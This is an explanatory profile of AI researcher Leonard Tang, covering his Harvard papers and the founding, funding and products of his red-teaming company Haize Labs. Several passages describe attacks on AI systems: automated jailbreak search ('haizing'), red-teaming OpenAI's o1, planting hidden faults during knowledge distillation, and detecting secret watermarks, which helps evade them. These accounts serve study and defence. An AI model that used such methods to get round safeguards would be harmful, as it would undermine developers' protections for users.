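# Leonard Tang: from Harvard mathematics and computer science to Haize Labs and Beacon

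## Who is Leonard Tang, and what did he research at Harvard?

Leonard Tang is an AI researcher and a co-founder of Haize Labs, a New York company that tests AI systems for failures. He studied mathematics and computer science at Harvard and published his first papers there in 2021. According to a conference profile, AI Engineer's *Leonard Tang*, he gave up a place on Stanford's doctoral programme in computer science before founding Haize Labs with Richard Liu and Steve Li in 2023. On 17 September 2026 Beacon Software announced that it had bought the company, and Tang became Beacon's vice president of AI research. Older profiles, including the biography he wrote for a 2026 technology conference, eMerge Americas' *Leonard Tang*, give his former job as chief executive of Haize Labs.

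A few terms come up throughout his work. A language model is an AI system trained on text that produces text in reply to an input. Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system fail so that its makers can fix the fault. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model break the rules its developer trained it to follow. Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps behaving correctly when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. In the textbook failure, an image classifier mislabels a photograph after changes too small for a person to notice.

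Tang's biography for eMerge Americas gives his degree subjects but no graduation year. His papers from May and June 2023 carry a Harvard College e-mail address, so he was probably an undergraduate until about then. He lists five research topics from his time as a student: adversarial robustness, pitfalls in mathematical reasoning, computational neuroscience, interpretability (the study of why a model gives the outputs it does) and language models. The *Leonard Tang* page in a database of computer-science authors lists 18 papers. Fourteen date from 2021 to 2023 and represent about eleven projects, since some are two versions of the same work. Other researchers may share his name, but all but one of the papers described below place him at Harvard. The other is a conference abstract that gives no affiliations, but both of his co-authors on it also wrote with him elsewhere. At least one paper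 matches each of his five topics, though the match for computational neuroscience is loose.

### Mathematical reasoning

Language models did badly at university mathematics in 2021 when they had to write out an answer directly. In *Solving Probability and Statistics Problems by Program Synthesis*, Tang, Ke and colleagues (2021) had a model write programs to compute the answers instead. A person reworded each question as a programming task, and Codex, an OpenAI model trained on text and then on computer code, wrote a program for it. The researchers ran the program and accepted any result within 1% of the known answer. Of the 40 questions, 20 came from an MIT course, Introduction to Probability and Statistics, and 20 came from Harvard's course STAT110 and an online collection of brainteasers for finance interviews.

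One of the Harvard questions shows the procedure well. In any 15 minutes there is a 20% chance of seeing at least one shooting star; what is the chance of seeing at least one in an hour? A student would work out the chance of seeing none in four intervals running and subtract it from one: 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.5904. Codex never did that calculation. The reworded question told it that an hour has four 15-minute intervals and asked for a simulation. The program it wrote draws a random number for each of the four intervals, counts the interval as a sighting if the number is 0.2 or less, and checks whether the hour had any sightings. It repeats this for 10,000 imaginary hours and reports the share with at least one star. The answer in the paper is 0.594, which is close enough. (With only 10,000 repetitions, chance alone would push a perfectly correct program outside the 1% margin in roughly one run out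 of five.)

Tang and colleagues reported that Codex produced correct programs for all 40 questions. How much credit Codex deserves depends on how people reworded the questions. Sometimes they only added "write a program" at the start. Often they added a hint, such as an instruction to use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. To measure the effort, the researchers used software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. The average similarity between a question and its reworded version was 0.80 for the MIT questions and 0.79 for the Harvard set, and the researchers concluded that minor changes were enough.

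That measure can miss the most important change. One MIT question describes a cereal box 30 cm tall in which the density of raisins at height h is 40 − h, and asks for the probability that a random raisin is in the bottom third. The hard part is recognizing that the answer is one integral divided by another. The reworded version told Codex to integrate from 0 to 10 and divide by the integral from 0 to 30, which left it only the arithmetic. Another question describes a drawer of 50 coins, with 30 fair, 10 biased towards tails and 10 biased towards heads, and asks for the odds of picking one biased towards tails. The reworded version described 10 white coins and 40 black ones and included the definition of odds. Codex's program divided 10 by 40. The researchers gave no success rate for the questions in their original wording, so there is no direct way to tell how much of the success came from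 the human rewording and how much from Codex.

The programs printed in the appendix also show that the perfect score is wrong. In one question, two equally good players keep playing games until one of them is two wins ahead. By symmetry, each has a 0.5 chance of winning the match, but the listed answer is 0.25 because the program plays only two games and counts how often the first player wins both. In another, a player may reroll a die once and keep the second result. The right answer is 4.25, but the program takes the higher of the two rolls, which averages about 4.47. In a third, someone arrives at random between noon and one o'clock, and the task is to find the probability that they arrive before 12:30. The program divides 0.5 by the sum of 0.5 and 0.5, which gives the right number without modeling arrival times. The researchers described a case where Codex reached the right answer by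 faulty logic and said they had inspected the code for such errors, but they evidently missed some.

Drori, Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the need for human help in a larger follow-up, *A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems* (2021, revised 2022). They sampled 25 questions from each of seven university courses and added problems from high-school competitions. Tang was one of 18 authors, and the list of contributions credits him with work on the datasets, running the models and checking solutions, among other things. Codex solved 71% of the course questions with only stock phrases added automatically, and 81% when the prompt also included similar questions it had already solved. The remaining 19% needed manual rewording.

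Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected to how the team described these results in *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems* (Davis, 2022). He pointed out that SymPy, a hand-built mathematics package, did the actual solving, while Codex translated English into calls to it. The sample also left out questions that needed a proof or an image. His most serious worry was that the system seemed to use the correct answer to decide when to try again with more examples, which a student with an unsolved problem could not do. Drori and colleagues' own description supports him, since they added another example whenever the code "does not output the correct answer". The 71% is therefore the safer number. Comparing it with the earlier paper's 100% gives only a rough idea of how much human rewording helped, because the questions and the version of Codex also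 differed. Davis still called the program impressive.

AI systems have since moved far beyond course exercises, and by late 2026 they were proving results that mathematicians had long left open.

The paper closest to "pitfalls in mathematical reasoning" is probably *Līla* (Mishra, Finlayson and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that Tang helped to build with researchers mostly from the Allen Institute for AI. *Līla* combines 20 existing datasets into about 134,000 questions, most of them with Python programs as worked solutions. The best model the team tested scored 60.4 out of 100. Earlier work had found language models brittle on mathematics, meaning that small changes in the input caused large changes in the output. The team therefore had people reword a sample of questions without changing the answers, for example by switching between active and passive voice. The model they had trained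 on all the tasks together did no worse on the reworded questions. Brittleness later became Tang's main theme at Haize Labs.

### Watermarks and jokes

The watermark paper is the student work closest to what Tang did later, because it examines a model's properties from outside, as a closed box. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the operator of a language model puts into its output so that software can later recognise the text as machine-made. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a higher score makes a token more likely to come next. In the scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret key and the last few tokens select a "green list", a fraction γ of the vocabulary, and every token on it gets a fixed bonus δ added to its score. Readers don't notice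 the pattern, but the text contains more green tokens than chance would produce, and anyone with the key can count them.

Tang, Uberti and Shlomi (2023), in *Baselines for Identifying Watermarked Large Language Models*, asked whether someone without the key to a watermark could tell that a model had one. Operators might prefer to keep a watermark secret, since known watermarks are easier to evade. The three students reasoned that a watermark works by shifting token probabilities, which an outsider can measure by asking the model the same question many times. Language models are very bad at choosing randomly, which helps with detection. When asked 10,000 times for a random number between 1 and 100, the open model Alpaca-LoRA chose some numbers far more often than others. This pattern is characteristic of the model, and a watermark distorts it.

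They proposed three tests. The random-number test collects 1,000 such numbers from a model and 1,000 from a version known to have no watermark, then compares them using a standard statistic, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The average-gap test sorts all the token scores and averages the gaps between adjacent ones. The amplification test puts many different passages before the same closing request. The green list depends only on the last few tokens, so it stays the same each time, and averaging the scores across prompts averages out the effect of the passages but keeps the bonus δ. The averaged scores then form two humps, one for green tokens and one for the rest.

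| Test | Needs the token scores? | Needs a comparison sample? | Can tell a watermark from an ordinary model update? | Works on other kinds of watermark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Average gap | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Amplification | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Tang and colleagues added watermarks to two open models, Flan-T5-XXL and Alpaca-LoRA, and tried the random-number test on 16 watermark settings in each. By their own threshold, the test detected 20 of the 32. It detected every watermark whose green list covered a tenth or a quarter of the vocabulary, but only one of the eight whose list covered three quarters, probably because a very long green list leaves most numbers as available as before. They ran the amplification test on Alpaca-LoRA, where it detected watermarks with a bonus of δ = 5 or more when the passages came from two large text collections,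 and δ = 7 or more when they came from one.

The average-gap test looks doubtful. Tang and colleagues calculated that a watermark would raise the average gap between adjacent ranked scores by γδ, but these gaps add up to the range from the lowest score to the highest, which a watermark can widen by at most δ. In a vocabulary of n tokens, the average gap can therefore rise by at most δ/(n − 1), which is negligible for vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens. They published no experiment with this test.

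Detecting a watermark in a commercial chatbot was harder still. The operator usually hides the token scores, which leaves only the random-number test, and an outsider has no unmarked copy to compare with. At best, an outsider can ask for random numbers week after week and watch for a change, but an ordinary update could also cause one. The students set up scripts to monitor public models this way, including chat interfaces that a student might use to cheat, but they reported no findings from them.

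In *The Naughtyformer*, Tang, Cai and colleagues (2022) collected 92,153 jokes from three Reddit forums, one each for clean, dark and dirty jokes, and added 10,710 news articles as examples of text that isn't a joke. They trained several small language models to sort the texts into these four groups, and the best reached 87.69% accuracy. On the simpler task of separating offensive from inoffensive text, it scored 92.88%, compared with 75.84% for an existing detector built for tweets.

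Those scores should be compared with a baseline. Dark jokes made up 77% of all the texts, so a program that always answered "dark" would have scored about 77% on the four-way task, assuming the test set had the same mix. On the offensive-or-not task, always answering "offensive" would have scored about 82%, higher than the tweet detector. The model clearly learned something, but less than a reader might assume from the raw scores. The labels also came from the forum where each joke was posted, not from anyone rating the jokes individually, so the model may partly have learned the house style of three forums.

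The 2022 version lists Steve Li as an author, which is also the name of a Haize Labs co-founder. *The Naughtyformer* (Tang, Cai and Wang, 2023), a shorter version for a 2023 conference, has the same scores but does not list him as an author. Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat (2024) later relied on the work's description of dark jokes in *A Two-Model Approach for Humour Style Recognition* when deciding which jokes to count as aggressive.

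Tang also worked on *MAUD* (Wang, Scardigli and colleagues, 2023), a reading-comprehension dataset of more than 39,000 examples from merger agreements, for which legal experts supplied the answers.

### Robustness, vision and explanations

Tang's earliest paper on adversarial robustness was *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), written with co-authors mainly at Berkeley and the University of Illinois. It aimed to make image classifiers handle fog, blur and deliberate tampering, and signal when their predictions were uncertain. Earlier methods tended to improve one of these at the expense of another. *PixMix* blended the training photographs with intricate pictures, mostly fractals, which are patterns that repeat at smaller and smaller scales. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, this reduced the error rate on corrupted pictures from 50.0% to 30.5% and made the classifier's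 confidence match its real accuracy much better. Deliberate attacks still nearly always worked, with the error rate on images altered to fool the classifier falling only from about 97% to 92.9%.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Tang, Shlomi and Cai, 2023) showed that an attacker can plant a hidden fault in a small model while it learns to imitate a larger one, even though the larger model continues to behave normally. This kind of imitation, known as knowledge distillation, is a common way of making cheap models.

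The nearest match for computational neuroscience is a machine vision study that draws on psychology. In 1987 the psychologist Irving Biederman showed people line drawings of objects with parts of the lines missing. They recognised the objects fairly well when the gaps were in the middle of a line and much worse when the corners were missing, which fitted his theory that people recognise objects from simple parts that meet at corners. In *Degraded Polygons Raise Fundamental Questions of Neural Network Perception*, Tang and Ley (2023) applied the same idea to neural networks. They trained the networks on complete shapes, from triangles and squares up to octagons, until the networks classified more than 99.7% of new complete shapes correctly. Then they erased 10% to 70% of each outline, either around the corners or in the middle of the sides.

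Three of the four networks showed the reverse of the human pattern. With 30% of the outline missing, a widely used network called ResNet-18 recognised 87.0% of hexagons missing their corners but 0.2% of those missing the middles of their sides. The fourth network, a newer type called a vision transformer, did about equally well on both. Networks first trained on fractals instead of photographs behaved even less like humans, although fractals had made classifiers more reliable in the work with Hendrycks.

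The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Tang and Ley tested no human subjects, and Biederman's subjects saw drawings of everyday objects for a tenth of a second, while the networks saw polygons with no time limit. The finding that the networks failed on such simple shapes is solid, but supporting the claim that they see in the opposite way to humans would require testing people on the same polygons. No paper in the database list deals with brain recordings or models of real neurons, so if Tang did that sort of neuroscience at Harvard, he does not seem to have published it.

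One of Tang's papers matches interpretability more clearly. Suppose a bank trains a neural network to decide on loans and uses standard software to show rejected applicants which facts counted against them. If the bank retrains the network and changes only the random numbers it starts from, the new network may be just as accurate, but the software may give an applicant different reasons. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, training 1,000 such networks for each of five financial datasets. Averaging the outputs of several networks made the explanations more consistent, but plain averaging requires a great many networks. The researchers therefore created extra networks with little additional computation, by slightly altering the ones they had or by sampling along paths between pairs of them. For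 the same number of trained networks, combining these two methods improved agreement by up to five times as much as plain averaging.

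## Why did he start Haize Labs instead of a Stanford PhD, and who backed it?

Tang gave up his place in Stanford's computer science PhD program without enrolling. In the biography he wrote for eMerge Americas, he joked that he "dropped out of, before starting, a Stanford PhD in computer science".

In an early job advert, *Research Intern*, Haize Labs' founders mention "turning down our Stanford PhD offers". The plural suggests that at least one of Tang's co-founders had an offer too, though the advert names nobody. The advert probably dates from around the middle of 2024, a few months before new doctoral students would have arrived at Stanford, because the founders wrote that they had started six months earlier and listed individual investors but not the venture capital firm that led a much larger investment that August. By then they had some money and listed the AI developers Anthropic and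 AI21 and the data company Scale AI among their users, so if that date is right, Tang took less of a risk than the story of a student walking away from Stanford suggests.

Tang has told interviewers why he started the company, which is slightly different from why he turned Stanford down. He told theCUBE, a technology interview show, that around 2023 and 2024 he saw a rush of "demo-ready" AI products. They were easy to build and looked impressive on Twitter, but "just never worked in production", meaning when real customers used them every day. He had given the news site VentureBeat a similar reason in June 2024. As Global Village Space's *Haize Labs* retold that interview, he wanted to work on the research problem of making AI safe and reliable, which he thought people were overlooking amid the hype.

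Tang said he always used Air Canada's chatbot as his example. It gave a passenger wrong information about discounted fares, and in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate him. In Tang's version, the chatbot gave a discount to a traveler who had asked about something else. Air Canada later became a Haize Labs customer, according to what looks like Haize Labs' own description of itself, reproduced on PamPam, a site for shared city maps.

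The closest thing to a stated reason for giving up Stanford appears in a later Haize Labs job advert, *Software Engineer, Full Stack*. The company wrote that its team had turned down "opportunities like Stanford PhD programs and Y Combinator" to work on making AI safe and reliable. Y Combinator gives young companies money and advice in return for a stake. In the earlier advert, the founders had boasted of getting into it more than once and declining each time.

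Tang seems to have seen the company as a way to continue his research. The early advert described reliability as the "most fundamental research problem in AI", and he wrote in his biography that much of his student work had gone into the company's technical plans. He also wrote there that he wanted to start "Bell Labs 2.0", after the telephone company laboratory that invented the transistor. He may have thought a doctorate unnecessary because a company would give him both research problems and paying customers, but this is an inference from what he wrote about the company.

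### The founders and the disputed date

Tang's co-founders, Richard Liu and Steve Li, had been his classmates at Harvard, according to Global Village Space. Tang became chief executive. Accounts from 2024 list Li and Liu as co-founders, without separate job titles.

The early advert lists the founding team's past work without saying who did what. One member had been the first student researcher at the Allen Institute for AI. This may well have been Tang, since he built the *Līla* mathematics benchmark with people from that institute. The list also includes leading research at a language-technology startup, writing matchmaking software for more than 50,000 students and building an educational charity. The same person may have done more than one of these.

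Liu's later role is unclear. When Beacon bought the company in September 2026, Dina (2026), in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*, reported that Li was moving to Beacon with Tang. The news site DevCuration found Tang and Li listed as co-founders on the company's team page, according to an article reproduced in *Haize Labs*, a company profile on the job-search site Simplify. Neither account mentions Liu, so they don't show whether he had left by then.

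Sources also disagree about when the company began. AI Engineer, Simplify and the *Haize Labs* entry on the job board of Stage 2 Capital, a venture capital firm, date it to 2023. The company's adverts and Tang's statement about the sale point to 2024. Best of AI's *Haize Labs is using algorithms to jailbreak leading AI models* (2024), a summary of the VentureBeat article, dates the launch to June 2024.

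| Date | Where it comes from | What it could refer to |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI Engineer, Stage 2 Capital, Simplify | The founders' first work on the idea, or the legal registration of the company |
| 2024 | Haize Labs' later job advert, Tang's statement on the sale, Dina | The start of the business |
| About January or February 2024 | Counting back from a September 2024 headline that put the company's age at seven months | The start of the business, dated more closely |
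| June 2024 | Best of AI | The public launch |

The business probably started in early 2024. Tang and the company both give that year, and the September headline from the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr is consistent with it. The sources for 2023 are all profiles by outsiders, including two job-site listings, which often draw on the same databases. The earlier date could still be right if the founders were working together before the end of 2023, which they may have been.

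They set up in New York, which Tang told theCUBE was deliberate. In Silicon Valley, he said, his customers would be "other tech nerds like myself", while in New York he could sell to lawyers, financiers, musicians and sports teams. He complained in a November 2024 Thinking On Paper podcast, *The 23-year Old Founder Quietly Making Your AI Safe And Reliable*, that older industries underestimate what AI can do and Silicon Valley often overhypes it. The company's adverts asked staff to come in six days a week.

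### The first press coverage

The Washington Post had already covered Haize Labs when VentureBeat published its article on 20 June 2024. The company's product at that point was the "Haize Suite", a set of algorithms that searched for jailbreaks. Until then, hobbyists had done much of the public jailbreaking. Global Village Space compared the company with one of them, known as Pliny the Prompter, who coaxes models into producing controversial or dangerous material. Haize Labs wanted to automate the search and sell the results to the models' makers.

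According to Best of AI, the company had already jailbroken dozens of models, including ones that worked with images, audio, video and computer code. That total doesn't measure how long each attempt took or how serious the resulting failures were, and a developer would need to know both before deciding what to fix first.

The founders planned to make money by testing models for the companies that build them and by selling software subscriptions to businesses that build applications on those models. In June 2024 they were offering a free trial version to selected applicants, who applied through an online form. They intended it for software developers, heads of information security and people responsible for legal compliance.

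Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the only client named in both summaries of the VentureBeat article. Mrinank Sharma, then Anthropic's adversarial robustness lead, also supported Tang's account in a quote on a May 2025 version of the Haize Labs website (Haize Labs, 2025). He called the company's red-teaming "extremely valuable" and said the results came in a form that let Anthropic act quickly to improve its models. In September 2024, 36Kr also listed Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download, as a user. That is weaker evidence of demand, because the founders' early advert names Hugging Face's founders among their investors.

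### The money

The first money came from angel investors, who are individuals putting their own money into very young companies. 36Kr reported that Haize Labs had raised $1.05 million this way. The company has named many of these backers without giving amounts. In the early advert it listed the founders of seven technology companies:

- Cognition and Replit, which make AI tools for programmers
- Hugging Face and Nous, which work on openly available models
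- Weights and Biases, whose software tracks the training of models
- Etched, which designs AI chips
- Okta, which sells login software

It also listed executives from the payments company Stripe, the defense company Anduril and Netflix. The later advert lists the same seven companies and adds executives from Google, Databricks and Robinhood, but it describes the whole group as having "backed + advised" Haize Labs, so some of the later names may be advisers who didn't invest.

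Haize Labs then raised $12.5 million in a seed round led by General Catalyst, a large American venture capital firm. Simplify dates the round to August 2024. A seed round is usually a startup's first large sale of shares to professional investors, often before it has much revenue, and it funds hiring and product development. The lead investor normally negotiates the terms and invests the most, and others join on the same terms. DevCuration found the amount and the lead investor in the company's recruiting materials, which also mention a place in AI Grant, a funding program for AI startups. The founders had turned down Y Combinator, but they evidently didn't object to startup programs in general.

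Signalbase's *Haize Labs Closes $12.5M Seed Round for AI Trust & Safety*, an undated funding notice, also gives $12.5 million but lists no investors. The company description on PamPam gives $13 million and lists General Catalyst as the backer. That figure could be the seed round rounded up, or the seed and angel money combined, which total $13.55 million.

Stage 2 Capital and Soma Capital may also have invested. Stage 2 Capital lists Haize Labs' jobs on its portfolio job board, and the company's *Vertical AI Lead* (2026) appeared on Soma Capital's job board. Venture firms mostly use such boards for companies they partly own, so both probably hold shares, but the listings don't prove this or show when they would have invested.

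The least certain figure is the valuation, which 36Kr reported in September 2024 as $100 million. A startup's valuation is the price investors pay for one share multiplied by the total number of shares. If the $100 million included the new money, which investors call a post-money valuation, the seed investors would have bought 12.5% of the company for their $12.5 million. If it did not, the company would have been worth $112.5 million after the round, and they would have bought about 11.1%.

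Either way, the founders would have given up a fairly small share of the company, since seed investors often take closer to a fifth. That would fit a round that investors were competing to join. But when DevCuration looked back in 2026, it found no first-hand source for any valuation. The size of the seed round is well supported because the company gave the figure itself, while the $1.05 million and $100 million figures come from press reports.

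The $100 million figure, even if accurate, is the price seed investors paid per share multiplied by every share in the company, not an offer to buy the whole company. Seed investors pay for a small stake in what a company might become, and they usually get the right to take their money back before the founders receive anything from a sale. That right makes their shares worth more than the founders', so applying their price to every share tends to overstate the company's value. Beacon did not disclose what it paid in 2026, so the sale can't be used to check the figure.

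### Should anyone sell jailbreaks?

Early coverage described the business as commercializing jailbreaks, and some people objected to it on ethical grounds. A system that finds ways around a model's safeguards can help attackers as well as the model's maker. Haize Labs had also drawn attention with a video of successful jailbreaks, and it invited the public to request models for it to break.

Tang replied that the company went on the offense to provide a defense, Global Village Space reported. The alarming examples in the video were meant to show why preventing such outputs mattered. He said the company would use its judgment on requests from the public and turn down any that involved dangerous content, such as child sexual abuse material or revenge porn.

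Defensive testing is a good argument for Haize Labs's private work for developers. Attackers will look for these faults whether or not Haize Labs exists, and a developer that hears about them first has a chance to act. Shanen Boettcher, AI21's chief AI policy officer, said on Haize Labs's website that the company's findings had improved one of AI21's systems. Companies choose their own testimonials, and neither Boettcher nor Sharma gave figures, but both worked for developers that had used the service.

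It covers the public side of the business less well. Tang's two examples of requests he would refuse are easy cases, since hardly anyone would defend them. The harder cases are requests where the output looks mild but the method would work just as well for something worse. Security researchers usually report a flaw to the maker privately and publish only after it is fixed. That is harder with language models, because a developer can block one jailbreak and leave the underlying weakness in place. Tang had met similarly stubborn weaknesses in his student work on image classifiers. The harm the company's publicity could do therefore depends on how much of the method it revealed, and a video of a model misbehaving can reveal very little.

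Another worry is that Haize Labs would have a conflict of interest. Tang told theCUBE that he expected AI to get something like SOC 2, a standard under which outside auditors check how a company protects its customers' data, and that he thought Haize Labs would do the testing. But the companies it tested would also be its paying customers, and it was selling them software to fix the problems it found. This would give it a reason to find plenty of faults before a sale and fewer afterwards. Regulators try to limit a similar conflict among financial auditors by restricting what else auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

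There was also a commercial objection, since only a few companies build the most capable models, and they can hire their own red teams. Simplify lists as a risk that OpenAI, Anthropic and AI21 could build comparable safeguards themselves within a year. Tang seems to have seen the limits of that market. When he spoke to theCUBE, Haize Labs was still testing models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, but he described the company's focus as "enterprise, enterprise, enterprise", meaning large businesses that wanted to use AI and had no red teams of their own.

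## What did Haize Labs build, and what does Tang say makes AI unreliable?

Haize Labs started by finding jailbreaks for AI developers. By 2026 it was selling large companies tools to test and supervise their own AI systems, and building some of those systems too.

In September 2024 Tang and two colleagues appeared on *Red Teaming o1 Part 1/2*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Tang said Haize Labs already had OpenAI, Anthropic and AI21 as customers. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) lists Haize Labs among six organisations that red-teamed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

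One of the colleagues said they had about a month with o1. They ran automated tests for common kinds of misuse, such as fraud and misinformation, and left advanced biology and chemistry to specialists. Tang said OpenAI replied to their messages within minutes, but he didn't know what it did with the results. OpenAI might have trained the model on them, or only used them to measure a finished version. Tang couldn't describe the attacks because of his confidentiality agreement, and he wouldn't say whether his team could read o1's hidden reasoning. An outsider can therefore confirm that Haize Labs tested o1, but not whether the testing made the model safer.

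The company moved towards business customers over the following year. In December 2024 it published an account of testing AI21's Jamba model against a code of conduct written for business use. By May 2025 Haize Labs was advertising four products on its website: Judge scored an application's outputs, Haize searched for failures, Monitor watched the running system and Robustify improved it. The organisers of the 2025 AI Engineer World's Fair put Tang's talk in the security track, but he told the audience that Haize Labs was "more of a QA company" (quality assurance). He said its customers included banks and healthcare firms, and that it had only four staff. The listing on PamPam also names large insurers and Epic Games as customers, though no other source confirms this.

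By 2026 the company had a "Reliability Harness" that tested agents in simulations before launch, then used guardrails and "supervisor models" to monitor them after launch, according to AI Engineer's profile of the company. Haize Labs was also building agents for its customers, which worsened the conflict of interest it already had from both testing AI systems and selling fixes for them. It continued its original business, red-teaming, which Dina still listed among its products in September 2026.

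### Brittle, not random

Tang set out his main argument in the World's Fair talk, which AI Engineer's *Fuzzing in the GenAI Era* reproduces in full. He argued that two nearly identical inputs can produce very different outputs, and that this is a bigger problem than randomness, which people often blame for AI failures. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, but developers can remove most of this variation by setting the model's "temperature", which controls how much chance affects its choice of words, to zero. The little that remains comes from how providers run their systems.

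Suppose an online shop refunds its delivery fee when a parcel arrives more than three days late. One customer writes, "My parcel came four days late. Can I have the delivery fee back?" and the shop's AI assistant agrees. Another writes, "Parcel came 4 days late, can I have the delivery fee back?" and the assistant refuses. The assistant might give each message the same reply a hundred times in a row, so the mistake isn't random, and a tester who tried only the first wording would never find it.

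Tang's technical name for this is "Lipschitz discontinuity". A function f satisfies the Lipschitz condition if there is a fixed number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|

The outputs can never be further apart than L times the distance between the inputs. In the shop example, let f be the refund in pounds, and suppose the two messages are 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). The refunds differ by £5, so L must be at least 50. If two messages only 0.01 apart got the same pair of replies, L would have to be at least 500. For some functions, no L is big enough. The square root is an example, because between 0 and x it rises by √x, which is 1/√x times the distance, and 1/√x grows without limit as x approaches 0.

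The term doesn't literally apply to text. There are only finitely many messages of a given length, and two different messages can't be arbitrarily close together, so some L always works. AI Engineer also treats the phrase as a metaphor rather than a formal claim. In practice, the size of L matters, but even a large L can be correct. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days, customers who bought something 30 and 31 days ago should get opposite answers. An application is brittle only when its answer changes but the right answer doesn't, so a tester has to know which differences should change the answer.

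In the talk, Tang cited well-known AI failures as evidence, including Air Canada's chatbot again and a Chevrolet chatbot that offered a pickup truck for one dollar. These examples don't show that brittleness was the cause, because nobody checked whether a slightly different wording would have got a better answer. The *Līla* benchmark from his student days is a mild counterexample, because the model trained on all its tasks did no worse on reworded questions. Brittleness is real, but the claim that it causes most failures is based on Tang's experience with customers.

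### How haizing works

Developers usually test an application on a "golden dataset", a fixed list of questions with answers written by experts. Tang objected that the list covers only a few of the things people might type, and that free-form answers are hard to score automatically even with an expert's answer for comparison.

The first problem is easy to underestimate. Suppose an application passes all 200 questions on its list. Even if those questions were a random sample of what customers ask, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 1,500 bad replies in 100,000 conversations. Experts don't choose questions at random, so the real rate could be even higher.

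Haizing adapts fuzz testing, in which engineers feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it. Ordinary software often crashes when it fails, so the failure is obvious. A chatbot that wrongly refuses a refund carries on politely, so something has to read and score its replies. For the online shop, haizing would work like this:

1. Software simulates customers who describe late parcels in different ways.
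2. The assistant replies to each of them.
3. A judge, usually another language model, scores the replies against the shop's refund policy.
4. The software uses the scores to choose the next customers. If replies to messages containing numerals score badly, it tries more of those.

The loop runs until it finds a failure or uses up its budget. It can stay close to what ordinary customers write or imitate someone trying to cause trouble.

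Tang said that if the budget runs out and nothing has turned up, "you're essentially ready for production", but that is too strong. The model he used as an example has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁵¹ ten-token messages, and a search can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The search will also never report a kind of mistake that the judge misses. And because it looks for low scores, it tends to find cases where the judge is wrong and the application is fine.

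Tang described two banks that used the method. Hungary's largest bank had a loan-calculation assistant that had to follow an 18-line code of conduct. Haize Labs found ways to make it misbehave, including in situations the code hadn't anticipated, and Tang said the bank fixed these problems and could then launch. A Fortune 500 bank wanted to use voice agents to collect debts, so Haize Labs varied the sound as well as the words, adding background noise and static. According to Tang, the bank said that five minutes on the platform did what had taken its own staff about three months. That is the customer's impression, since nobody checked that the two rounds of testing covered the same things.

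### Verdict and the trouble with judges

Haizing needs a good judge, but Tang has said that LLM judges can be bad. On The Cognitive Revolution he said that an off-the-shelf model asked to rate harmfulness from 1 to 10 was "pretty horribly calibrated". His team had people review the cases where its judges' ratings were least certain. In the 2025 talk he said that judges produce made-up reasons for their scores and often change their verdicts when someone swaps the order of two answers.

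In *Verdict*, Kalra and Tang (2025) presented the company's first answer, a free software library for combining several model calls into one judge. One call might argue for an answer, another check that argument, and a third decide. They called this "judge-time compute", or more computation for each judgment. The library also makes each judge answer on a fixed scale and can use the model's probabilities as well as its final choice. If a judge gives a score of 4 a 60% chance and 5 a 40% chance, the library can record 4.4, where an ordinary judge would report 4.

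Combining several judges can give more accurate verdicts than using one. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But judges often make the same mistakes. If all three gave the same verdict on half the questions and judged the other half independently, the majority would be right only 84.8% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, the majority would be right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

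Kalra and Tang tested Verdict on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | The judge's task | Verdict | GPT-4o alone | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Tell unsafe requests from safe ones that look similar | 96.44% | 96.00% | 96.00% (o1 and GPT-4o) |
| JudgeBench | Pick the objectively correct answer from a pair | 63.55% | 56.57% | 75.43% (o1-preview) |
| ExpertQA | Spot factual errors in answers to experts' questions | 79.17% | 64.67% | 69.91% (o1) |

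The XSTest result is practically a tie, since Verdict's lead amounts to two of the benchmark's 450 requests. Kalra and Tang wrote that Verdict came second only to the o1 models on JudgeBench, but their table also shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead of it, at 64.29%. Still, the Verdict judge, which ran entirely on GPT-4o, beat GPT-4o alone by seven points.

The most impressive of the three results is on ExpertQA, where Verdict scored 14.5 points higher than GPT-4o alone. Verdict ran three copies of a GPT-4o judge, had a second step check each one's explanation, and combined the results. Copies of one model probably share many errors, so the checking step may have contributed more to the gain than the voting, but the combined score doesn't show how much each contributed.

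Tang overstated this result in his talk. He said that Verdict had beaten o1 while running on GPT-4o mini, a smaller, cheaper model, at less than a third of o1's cost. In the published table, the mini version scored 67.72%, below o1's 69.91%, and only the version built on the full GPT-4o scored higher than o1. AI Engineer pointed out the mismatch.

Another figure from the talk is hard to interpret. Tang said a voice-agent company had seen a 38% increase in agreement with human judgments after adopting Verdict. He compared Verdict with the customer's own staff, while a Haize Labs case study compared it with a single GPT-4o judge. He also didn't say whether he meant 38 percentage points or a relative increase. Starting from 50% agreement, the first would give 88% and the second 69%.

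### Training without an answer key

The company's other approach was to train better judges, which can also help to train other models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher next time. This works well when a computer can check the result, as in arithmetic. A sympathetic reply to an angry customer can't be checked that way, so developers use a reward model, a judge that supplies the score.

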